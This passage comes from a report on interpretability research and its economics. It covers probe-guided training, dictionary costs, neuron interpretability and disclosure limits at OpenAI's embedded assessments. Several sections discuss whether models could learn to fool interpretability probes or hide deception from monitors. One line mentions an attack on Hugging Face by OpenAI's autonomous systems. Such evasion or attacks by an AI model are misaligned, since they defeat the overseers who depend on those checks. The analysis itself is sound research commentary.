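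Prasad and colleagues then tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model. They used the reward probes to choose among 32 replies, first with activations from the original Gemma and then with those from the trained one, and the rates of successful correction and retraction were essentially the same. The test used a single training run. More importantly, the frozen copy had removed the incentive to disguise activations, so the result is roughly what one would expect. It is good evidence that this design is safe at this scale, but weak evidence about simpler designs that score the live model's own activations. Prasad and colleagues say that more training might change the result.

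Retraining the probe every few hundred steps is probably worse than keeping it fixed. Retraining would help the probe keep up with a model that was moving its signals around, but it would also reward the model for putting those signals in a form that no probe could read. With a fixed probe, researchers could still try training a new one afterwards.

McGrath's longer-term plan goes beyond rewards. Training changes a model by computing a gradient, which gives the direction in which each internal number should move to fit the data better. Goodfire uses a dictionary to break the gradient into concepts. For each feature $i$ it computes

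$$a_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)\,(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{g}_t)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, $f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)$ is the feature's strength at token $t$, $\mathbf{w}_i$ is its direction and $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient there. A feature with a large $a_i$ is one that training on this text would affect strongly. In McGrath's example, the text solves arithmetic problems in pirate language. Ordinary training on many such texts makes the model better at arithmetic and also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. The aim is to keep the first lesson and discard the second.

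McGrath says that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work because the data still pushes the model to talk like a pirate, and the model learns to do so in another way. He says that Goodfire has methods that avoid this by "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that computes the gradient), and that models have not learned to get around these methods in the company's experiments so far. The essay only outlines the methods, so outsiders cannot judge them as they can the hallucination system.

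In *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a February 2026 LessWrong post, Satya Benson asked whether choosing among parts of the gradient really differs from training against a detector. A commenter replied that it would differ only if researchers could correctly interpret every part, which they can't, and that the training pressure would move into the parts they don't understand. This is a serious objection, given how much information DeepMind's dictionaries lost about harmful intent. The best counter-argument is that training usually finds the easiest solution. If a model can learn to tell the truth more easily than it can learn to fool the detector, an imperfect detector may be good enough, which would explain why the hallucination system held up. Deception might be different, because a model that benefits from it has more to gain from hiding it.

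McGrath also proposes that developers train with tools that take little compute, such as dictionaries, and examine the finished model with separate tools that were not used in training. For the second set, he suggests activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents that investigate a model at length. He concedes that the most successful tools so far rest on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, so training that defeats one may defeat several. A good test of the dispute would be to train one model on its live activations and another through a frozen copy, for far longer than the 360 steps Goodfire used, and then search both with tools that were not used in training either.

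### Goodfire's limits on selling the technique

In *themanxloiner's shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began with a question about Goodfire's Series B, McGrath wrote that he would endorse such training in a frontier model only if someone found a strong solution for separating training tools from testing tools. He also thought frontier developers were highly unlikely to be among Goodfire's main customers, because each would want exclusive rights, the price would have to be enormous, and a developer paying that much would be tempted to copy the technique and cut Goodfire out.

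His critic in the thread replied that the more likely route was for a frontier developer to buy the company. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire that summer make this look like a good prediction, although the reports of those talks don't show that OpenAI wanted the training methods. McGrath did not entirely rule out frontier customers. He said Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, or modest improvements such as reducing hallucinations with the method the critics had been discussing.

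### How far small models stand in for frontier ones

Of the tests above, only Anthropic's, in 2024, used a model that a frontier developer was selling at the time. The others used Phi-3 Mini and Gemma models with 2 billion to 12 billion weights, which are far weaker than the systems companies now sell. Some results should carry over to larger models better than others.

Prompting will probably keep its lead over steering. In AxBench, prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on the Gemma model with 2 billion weights to about 1.07 on the one with 9 billion, while dictionary steering stayed below 0.2 on both. Better models follow instructions better, so a customer of a frontier model has even less reason to pay for a feature that steers it toward a topic such as baseball.

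Linear probes for harmful requests were nearly perfect on a small model and cost almost nothing to run, so they should also work on larger models. Smith and colleagues expected them to be useful for monitoring frontier models. Interpretability does have an advantage here, but as at Rakuten, it is mainly that it is cheaper.

The hallucination result is harder to extrapolate to frontier models. A frontier model may be much better than Gemma at grading its own claims, which would shrink the probe's 15-point lead. Its answers may also be longer and more technical, and so more expensive to check by web search, which would make the probe's saving more valuable. Tests on a 12-billion-weight model can't show which effect is larger.

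The evasion test generalizes least to frontier models. Gemma 3 12B did not learn to fool a frozen copy of itself in 360 steps, but a more capable model trained for longer would have more ability and more time to learn how. A developer that wanted to use the method on a frontier model would have to repeat the test on that model, using a detector kept out of training.

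## The cost of dictionary learning on very large models

A useful dictionary gives its owner a lasting advantage only if competitors can't cheaply build their own. Most of the experiments above used models with 12 billion weights or fewer, and a university group can train dictionaries for models of that size. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights. In early 2026 Goodfire trained a dictionary on it and described the engineering. Google DeepMind has published totals for a much broader effort on smaller models. Together, the two accounts give a fair idea of what the money is spent on.

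### From text to a working dictionary

Building and using a dictionary takes six steps.

1. Researchers choose a large body of text and run the model over it.
2. Software copies the activations at one or more layers while the model computes them.
3. The software saves the activations to disk or streams them straight into training.
4. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations.
5. A language model writes a label for each feature.
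6. Serving software runs the dictionary beside the model, so that users can search the features and steer with them.

Saving the activations takes a startling amount of space. Suppose a layer's activation has 4,096 numbers, each number takes 2 bytes, and the text is a billion tokens long:

$$10^9 \times 4{,}096 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 8.2 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}$$

Storing the activations from one layer would take 8.2 terabytes, while the text itself would fit in about 4 gigabytes. For a model with forty such layers, the activations would take about 330 terabytes.

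Streaming activations avoids storing them, but researchers must run the model again whenever they want another dictionary, and they usually want several. At some points in Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained twelve dictionaries, one for each combination of four sizes and three levels of sparsity. A laboratory that saves the activations can run the model once and train all twelve dictionaries from them. It can also shuffle the activations first, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations and training works better on a varied mixture.

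The storage needed for activations depends on the amount of text, the number of layers and the width of each layer, and has little to do with the number of weights. Each of Kimi K2's activations has 7,168 numbers, fewer than the 8,192 of Llama 3.3 70B, which has about a fourteenth as many weights. This is because Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains hundreds of small blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so most of the trillion weights play no part in processing any given token. Such a model is hard to run, but its activations take no more space than those of a much smaller one.

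### Harvesting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, published in February 2026, describes how the company collected the activations. Tens of millions of tokens are enough to train a useful dictionary on a small model, but a large model represents more concepts and finer distinctions, so Goodfire estimated that it needed billions. It ran 3 billion tokens, roughly half the length of English Wikipedia, through the model and saved the activations from one layer. By the calculation above, these would take about 43 terabytes, and Goodfire compressed them to about 33.

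A simple program that handled 100 tokens a second would have needed 347 days. Goodfire instead modified SGLang, an open-source inference server (software that runs a model efficiently for many users at once). Inference servers use several techniques to run fast, and each makes activations harder to collect.

The first trick is to process unrelated texts together. If documents of 5, 3 and 2 tokens arrive together, the server joins them into one list of ten tokens, and the harvesting software has to work out that the sixth activation belongs to the second document. SGLang also cuts long documents into pieces, so one document's activations can arrive in several batches. Goodfire's software therefore labeled each activation with its origin and reassembled the documents afterwards.

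The model is also too large for a single GPU, so eight GPUs each hold a slice of the weights and compute part of every layer's result. Goodfire copied the activations just after the GPUs had combined their results, so it didn't have to write code to piece together eight fragments. It also ignored one of SGLang's speed features, which mainly helps when a model writes text. Goodfire only needed the model to read text, which is much faster because a model can process many tokens of a finished document at once but must write an answer one token at a time.

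Copying activations straight from the GPU to disk would have stalled the model at every step, so Goodfire's software first copies each activation into a reserved area of the GPU's own memory, which takes very little time. A background process then moves it to the computer's main memory, and another sorts, compresses and writes the data to disk while the model keeps running.

With these changes, a server with eight GPUs harvested 14,000 tokens a second, and ten such servers finished in about six hours. A more naive approach would have taken the same machines closer to a week. At an assumed rent of $3 per GPU-hour, the six-hour run's 480 GPU-hours would cost about $1,400, while a week would cost about $40,000. Storing 33 terabytes would add about $660 a month at two cents per gigabyte. A month of one engineer's time costs more than the six-hour run, so skilled staff are the expensive part of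 a harvest like this, at least for a company that does it once.

*Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes how Goodfire had already trained two dictionaries on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, using an inference engine it built for the purpose. The Kimi work also made steering easier, because software that can read an activation in the middle of the network needs only modest changes to overwrite it. Goodfire used the finished dictionary to steer Kimi's written reasoning as the model produced it. Goodfire says that prompts generally affect a model's outputs but not its reasoning, which would give steering an advantage it lacked in the tests against prompting. That claim is probably too strong, since a user can tell a model what to consider, and Goodfire showed examples of steering without comparing it with prompts.

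The post doesn't give the dictionary's size or training cost, both of which could be large. A dictionary with a million features on Kimi's activations would have about 14 billion weights, more than all of Gemma 3 12B.

### Covering every layer

Gemma Scope 2 emphasized breadth over size, unlike Goodfire's work. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries at three points in every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. They also trained transcoders, which are networks that imitate what one block of a layer computes instead of copying its activations. Google DeepMind (2025) reported totals of about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained weights.

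That is over 3,000 times as much data as Goodfire kept for a model some forty times larger. Storing all of it would cost about $2.2 million a month at two cents per gigabyte, although Google owns its data centres and presumably did not keep everything for long. Google DeepMind reports that the first Gemma Scope, in 2024, needed about 22 petabytes and more than a fifth of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Covering a model thoroughly therefore takes far more storage and computation than studying one layer, even when the model is small.

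Following a concept across layers takes even more computation. A cross-layer transcoder uses features from one layer to help explain that layer and every later one, so it needs a separate set of directions for each such pair of layers. Ten layers have 55 of these pairs, and sixty layers have 1,830. McDougall and colleagues saved computation by skipping inactive features, spread the weights over many chips, and started training from dictionaries they had already built for single layers. Even so, they trained complete cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion weights.

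Storage is the easiest of these costs for a small company to reduce. Tilde Research's *Activault* keeps activations in object storage, the cheap bulk storage that cloud companies rent out. Tilde says that it cuts the cost of managing activations by a factor of four to eight and can handle petabytes. Other groups can use the same files instead of each running the model. Tilde has put the code online.

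### How many features would be enough

Anthropic's work suggests that no existing dictionary comes close to describing a large model completely. In 2023 its researchers applied dictionary learning to a toy model with one layer and 512 neurons. A year later they extracted 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. Anthropic reported that Sonnet could name every London borough, yet the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. The company also said that finding all of Sonnet's features by the same method would take far more computation than training Sonnet had.

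Rare concepts drive the cost of dictionary learning. Anthropic's researchers suggested that if a concept appears once in a billion tokens, a dictionary may need around a billion features before one of them represents it. For activations of width 4,096, such a dictionary would have 8.2 trillion weights, about eight times as many as Kimi K2 has. Collecting even a hundred examples of the concept would take 100 billion tokens, which would produce about 820 terabytes of activations for each layer.

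Each feature also needs a label. McDougall and colleagues gave a language model passages that do and don't activate a feature and had it write an explanation. They then gave a model the explanation and a shuffled set of passages and asked it to pick out the ones that activate the feature. If this takes 5,000 tokens per feature, labelling a million features takes 5 billion tokens, more text than Goodfire ran through Kimi, and costs about $5,000 at a dollar per million tokens. This money may be spent on a poor dictionary because, as McDougall and colleagues note, researchers have no agreed way to measure a dictionary's quality.

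### Reading neurons without a dictionary

Spending on dictionary learning rests on the belief that a model's own neurons are too muddled to interpret. Goodfire has argued against this belief for much of late 2026. In this work, a neuron is a unit in a layer's feed-forward block. The block computes a number for each neuron from the layer's activation, multiplies it by that neuron's fixed direction, and adds the result back to the activation. A neuron is therefore already much like a dictionary feature, with a strength and a direction, and finding it requires no extra training.

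In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata examines the image model Inception v1. When researchers first studied it, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. With the same data and model size, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep networks learn, he found that 99 to 100 per cent of the last-layer neurons were interpretable. He concludes that the original neurons were hard to interpret mostly because of faults in the architecture and weak tools, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for that model.

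For language models, he relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that about 90 per cent of these halves have one main function and another 7 per cent have two related ones. He says the share depends on the minimum activation counted and on what qualifies as one function. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

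In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they kept the strongest activations among the experts' neurons and set the weakest 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9 per cent. If the loss had been 2.0, for example, the typical probability the model gave to the correct token would have fallen from about 13.5 to 12.8 per cent.

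The researchers then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and describe each in a sentence or so. Using a description, a second model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison was with random text, and a passage about Colorado is much easier to tell from a random passage than from one about Utah. Two harder tests also went fairly well. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with values simulated from its description, they repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. They could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

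Anthropic's fellowship programme has produced similar results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for two inputs that look unrelated, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

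Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested neurons on open-weight models. Neuron directions steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Dictionaries also usually detect less well than simple probes, so a company whose customers want detection would still do better to collect good labels. For steering, and for exploring a model without labels, neurons may do much of what a dictionary does, with no training cost.

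### Doubts about the neuron findings

The 92 per cent figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In all four model families that don't use mixture-of-experts, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
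|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion weights | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but nobody can read 286,000 neurons to explain one word. Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries with 100 active features in each of the largest model's 62 layers would leave 6,200 features to read. The comparison is rough because neurons and dictionaries do not preserve the model's predictions equally well, but it suggests that dictionaries still compress usefully. Most explanations don't need every neuron, though. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing, in November 2025, that circuits built from neurons can be small and faithful to the model.

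inneratom-ai also found that Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which processes every token, out of the pruning. With that expert counted, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12 per cent were enough. This makes the result weaker, but 12 per cent is still sparse.

Mixture-of-experts models may also be unusually easy to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* compared twelve models and found that units in mixture-of-experts models tend to respond to one concept, especially when few experts process each token. This may be partly because the router sorts tokens before they reach the neurons, so an expert that receives only numbers will have neurons that appear to specialise in numbers. inneratom-ai found signs of this in two models but has not checked the one Goodfire tested, where the choice of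 expert depends less on which token is being processed. Cammarata says that ordinary and mixture-of-experts models look about the same in his audits. inneratom-ai's ongoing labelling study should help to test this.

The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters asked Goodfire which documents it had used and proposed harder ones: gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. This is reasonable because a safety inspector cares most about unusual situations, where a neuron's description that holds on ordinary web pages could fail. testingthewaters also regretted that outsiders cannot tell whether the results apply to closed models with unpublished designs, but expected that some do.

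Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Cammarata concedes that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. If a model represents deception as a pattern across thousands of neurons, each with an innocuous description, labelling them one by one would miss the pattern.

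Goodfire had commercial reasons both for and against publishing the claim that neurons are enough. If the claim is true, the company's skill at training dictionaries on huge models loses some of its value. But Goodfire also sells Silico, a research agent, and there is plenty of work for such an agent in studying neurons.

### Who can enter and who gains

Judging by the published costs, many groups could afford to train a single dictionary. A start-up, a university with a decent grant or a government institute could harvest activations from one layer of Kimi K2 for a few thousand dollars if it had the right engineers, and Goodfire's post would help them avoid some mistakes. Training the Qwen3 dictionaries took He and colleagues just fourteen export-grade chips. But probably only a large technology company or a well-funded state would build a suite like Gemma Scope 2.

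Reading neurons directly would lower the barrier further, though much of the remaining cost would shift to labelling. Judging by inneratom-ai's figures, Gemma 3 27B has about 1.3 million neurons. If describing each one took 5,000 tokens, describing them all would cost about $6,700 at a dollar per million tokens. If an agent used 200,000 tokens on experiments for each neuron, the cost would be nearer $270,000. Most governments could afford that, and the price of running models has been falling quickly.

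The cost of a dictionary is a poor guide to its value. Google DeepMind spent heavily on the first Gemma Scope, and its own researchers then found that a simple probe was better at detecting harmful requests. Conversely, neuron descriptions that cost a few thousand dollars could be worth a great deal to a developer that used them to find and fix a fault in a model with millions of paying users.

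## What companies publish and what they keep private

Companies were deciding how much of their interpretability work to publish before there was much of a market for it, and their releases follow a fairly consistent pattern. They publish most of their methods and give away trained dictionaries for models that anyone can download, but they don't release the dictionaries for the models they sell.

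### Releases for open and closed models

In June 2024 OpenAI described an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4, then its main model. It released the training code, along with autoencoders for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that was already free to download. It also let people browse a selection of GPT-4's features on a website, but it kept the GPT-4 autoencoder private.

Anthropic similarly shared its circuit-tracing method but kept Claude's weights and the transcoders it trained for Claude private. The method diagrams how features in one layer of a model influence features in later layers and, eventually, the model's answer. Anthropic's researchers used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. Two months later, members of the company's fellowship programme released software that draws the same kind of diagram for small open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 2 2B. Outsiders can use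 the software to trace how Gemma completes a sentence, but they would need the private weights and transcoders to check Anthropic's findings about Claude.

The table lists the main releases by the four companies, with what each holds back.

| Company | Released for open-weight models | Kept private for frontier or clients' models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Autoencoders for GPT-2 small, with training code (2024) | The GPT-4 dictionary, apart from sample features |
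| Anthropic | Circuit-tracing software (2025) | Dictionaries and transcoders for Claude, apart from selected features and diagrams |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope (2024) and Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Any dictionaries for Gemini, and the probes that monitor it |
| Goodfire | Dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1 (2025) | Dictionaries and findings for clients' private models, unless the client agrees to publish |

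OpenAI and Anthropic were already withholding their best dictionaries when Goodfire announced its first funding round in August 2024, so the market for interpretability can't have been the reason. Both companies also kept their models' weights secret, and a dictionary is of little use to outsiders without the weights. So the fact that frontier dictionaries are still private in 2026 is poor evidence that commercial pressure has closed the field.

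Goodfire announced on 10 January 2025, soon after it began charging for Ember, that it was making the dictionaries for both of Ember's models open source. Anyone with enough hardware could then use for free the part of Ember that ordinary hosting companies didn't offer. Goodfire presumably expected to gain more from the publicity than from keeping the dictionaries private.

Goodfire also released its two DeepSeek R1 dictionaries, but such releases seem to have become rarer. Of thirteen posts on its company blog between November 2024 and February 2026, only one, from January, announces dictionaries, while two announce partnerships. This count is weak evidence because Goodfire publishes its research papers elsewhere. But its 2026 post on Kimi K2 describes the harvesting method and omits even the dictionary's size.

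### Licences and patents

The released tools have permissive licences that do not exclude competitors or foreign users. OpenAI's autoencoder code and the circuit-tracing software both use the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope under a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution.

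Most of the restrictions come from the underlying models' licences and terms of use. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 requires any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask for permission, and the terms for Gemma 3 let Google restrict uses that break its rules. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, so Goodfire's R1 dictionaries work on a model with almost no conditions on its use.

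Little is publicly known about any patents the four companies hold on sparse autoencoders or steering. The basic methods would be hard to patent now, because researchers have already published them. A patent would also be hard to enforce. If Goodfire patented a steering method, it couldn't see whether OpenAI was using that method on its own servers.

The absence of visible patents is weak evidence that there are none. The US patent office normally publishes an application eighteen months after filing, so one filed after early June 2025 would usually still be hidden in December 2026. Goodfire developed its reward probes and predictive data debugging between those dates. A published application would add to the public record, since inventors have to explain how their inventions work. A company that wants to hide a method relies on secrecy and contracts instead of patents.

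### OpenAI's contracts with outside testers

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with groups that test its models before release. A tester may use its own results for research and publication if the use is not commercial, reveals no confidential information, and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, that model's outputs, and anything the tester created by using it. The terms of the agreement are also confidential.

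If a tester trained a dictionary on an unreleased model in March and OpenAI released the model in June, the dictionary would be confidential until the release. After that, the tester would still need written approval to publish it, and OpenAI might object on other grounds. If OpenAI only ever used the model internally, the dictionary would stay confidential. Under another excerpt, most duties of confidentiality end after two years, but trade secrets are protected for as long as they remain trade secrets.

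Such terms affect interpretability more than ordinary testing. Once a model is on sale, anyone can test how well it writes computer viruses, for example, and compare the result with the official one. But if the model is closed, people outside the company still cannot repeat a probe's reading. If OpenAI removes the evidence behind an interpretability finding, readers have to take it on trust.

These terms would also be awkward for a supplier with other customers, because the tester may use confidential information only in its work for OpenAI. One excerpt exempts anything the tester develops independently, but only if the people who develop it never had access to OpenAI's information. A researcher who learned a useful technique inside OpenAI could not rely on that exemption when applying it to another client's model. This would limit how much knowledge spreads between competitors through a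 company like Goodfire. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and Goodfire may well have negotiated different terms.

OpenAI can review a publication without censoring its conclusions. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described one such review in a footnote to its assessment of how OpenAI had estimated the worst misuse of gpt-oss, an open-weight model. The review changed none of METR's conclusions, nor did the review of its earlier report on GPT-5. But OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison between a published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR had used the comparison to discuss how OpenAI followed up on METR's advice to set clearer risk thresholds, so readers lost evidence about whether outside advice had any effect. Neither assessment depended on the model's internals, which OpenAI would have much more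 reason to protect.

### Four outside groups inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that four outside groups would work within the company: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire. Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September, after details of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems became public, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic had already made a similar pledge.

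The four groups have quite different jobs. The table draws on Transluce's announcement and on OpenAI's descriptions of the other three, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Group | What it examines | What it works with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training records, monitoring systems |
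| Goodfire | Training runs, which it monitors and debugs | Model internals, through its own platform |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date; probably also its monitors | Saved copies of the model from that run, its transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts |

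#### Access

OpenAI's protocol provides for a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI supplies. Transluce can use some of its own tools and ask for more access during the pilot, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

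Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups really seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved beforehand. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

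#### Conflicts of interest and cooling-off

OpenAI reviews and approves each Transluce employee who takes part, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI pays for the computing. OpenAI's protocol also includes conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Auditing has similar restrictions. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. An assessor who hopes for a job at OpenAI, like an auditor who hopes for one at a client, has a reason to be lenient.

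Goodfire's conflicts of interest are different. Anthropic owns shares in it, and OpenAI had recently considered buying it, though Goodfire reportedly turned down the approach. A rule about individual job moves addresses neither problem. Reassuring OpenAI about Anthropic's stake would require strict limits on what Goodfire's embedded staff can tell their colleagues, and such limits would not stop Goodfire from being tactful towards a possible buyer.

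#### Publication and delay

Apollo will publish two reports. One covers whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, and the other covers tests, internal use and whether such behaviour would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

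Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses "meta-transparency" to mean the right to explain its conditions and limits publicly, and treats this as essential to the pilot. This right is a clear improvement on the 2025 excerpts, under which the terms were secret, and it has already been useful. In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Under the older terms Apollo might have had to keep that complaint private.

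Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Other researchers won't see the complete version, but it will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that also hears disputes executives can't settle.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published that September, also give the company time to fix problems before findings are published. The November protocol provides for "responsible disclosure periods". The idea comes from software security, where people who find a flaw commonly give the maker about 90 days to repair it. Repairing a model could easily take longer if it needs more training. Until the findings are published, other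 developers whose models may have the same fault won't know to look for it.

### Goodfire's place in the pilot

OpenAI describes Goodfire's main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", whereas the other three groups came to check whether OpenAI's safety measures work. Goodfire's assessments are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire "will also publish learnings and findings as the collaboration progresses". Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, though he was happy that OpenAI was getting help with interpretability.

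He is probably right, because a group that shares its findings first with the engineers who will act on them is acting as a supplier. Earlier in 2026, McGrath did not expect frontier developers to be among Goodfire's main customers, but by November the company's staff were going to work on training inside one.

The promise to publish is also looser than Apollo's. Apollo has said its reports will cover methods, conclusions, limitations and the questions it couldn't assess. "Learnings" from Goodfire could be a technique that anyone can repeat, or a favorable story about a bug Goodfire helped fix, like its sales page about Rakuten. But OpenAI could have given the same work to its own staff and published nothing, so anything Goodfire publishes is a gain for outsiders.

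### Whether the private share is growing

The hopeful interpretation of this record is that companies publish their methods and keep the applications private, and most of the releases fit it. Anyone can read how to train a sparse autoencoder, trace a circuit or collect activations from a model with a trillion weights. The private part is mostly what companies found when they used these methods on their own models. Other sciences work similarly. For example, a chemist can publish a technique for measuring impurities without publishing the results for every client's product.

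Goodfire's work on training fits this pattern less well. In February 2026 the company published a detailed account of its hallucination system, which it had tested on a 12-billion-parameter model, but McGrath's essay of the same month only outlined the company's methods for controlling what a model learns from its data. Those methods are probably worth more to a developer, and they were closer to the product Goodfire was about to sell. A single case could have an innocent explanation, such as unfinished experiments, but this is what one would expect if commercial value decides what gets published.

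The worry is that companies are publishing a shrinking share of their results, which is hard to test from public documents. Suppose a company obtained twelve useful results in 2024 and published ten, then obtained fifty in 2026 and published fifteen. An outsider counting papers would think openness had grown by half, although the published share had fallen from 83 per cent to 30. Nobody outside the companies knows the totals, and when a contract forbids a tester from disclosing results on an unreleased model, readers can't tell that anything is missing.

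Embedded work makes that problem worse, because more of the research takes place where only the client can see it. It also offers a rare chance to see where companies draw the line between what they publish and what they keep private. If Goodfire's work at OpenAI leads it to publish a new method that a university could repeat on Kimi K2, the hopeful interpretation will look much stronger. A series of reported successes without the methods would suggest that the most useful techniques are now becoming private along with the models.

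## How rival states have treated interpretability in practice

Governments can restrict interpretability research that companies would otherwise publish, and they can also fund it. The United States and China have both said interpretability is worth funding. Neither appears to have restricted the publication of interpretability results, and the subject has hardly come up in talks between them.

### American support

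In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of policies for keeping the United States ahead in AI. The White House argued that advanced AI is hard to rely on in defence and other work where lives are at stake, because developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. It recommended a technology programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to improve interpretability, control over AI systems and their resistance to attack. It also wanted interpretability to be a priority in the next national plan for AI research, and proposed hackathons in which academics would look for flaws in AI systems.

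The plan gave the DARPA programme no budget or deadline, so it is evidence of what the administration wanted but not of what agencies have spent since. The most easily traced federal support came earlier, in 2024, when the National Science Foundation granted $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service led from Northeastern University that lets researchers run experiments on the internals of open-weight models too large for their own computers. Goodfire's work inside OpenAI in late 2026 came from a private agreement after a security failure, not from the government's programme.

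In the same plan, the White House called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls and for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. It also encouraged American developers to release open-weight models. For interpretability, these policies conflict, because every open-weight release gives foreign laboratories another model to study.

### Chinese support and Llama Scope

The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research, runs a programme on "explainable and generalisable" AI methods, and the government's Global AI Governance Action Plan calls for more investment in interpretability. Official support for mechanistic work is probably weaker than this suggests, because the usual Chinese term, 可解释性, covers both interpretability and explainability, the broader aim of giving people reasons for a system's decisions. A grant for a medical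 classifier that justifies its diagnoses would come under the same heading as one for a dictionary of a language model's internal features.

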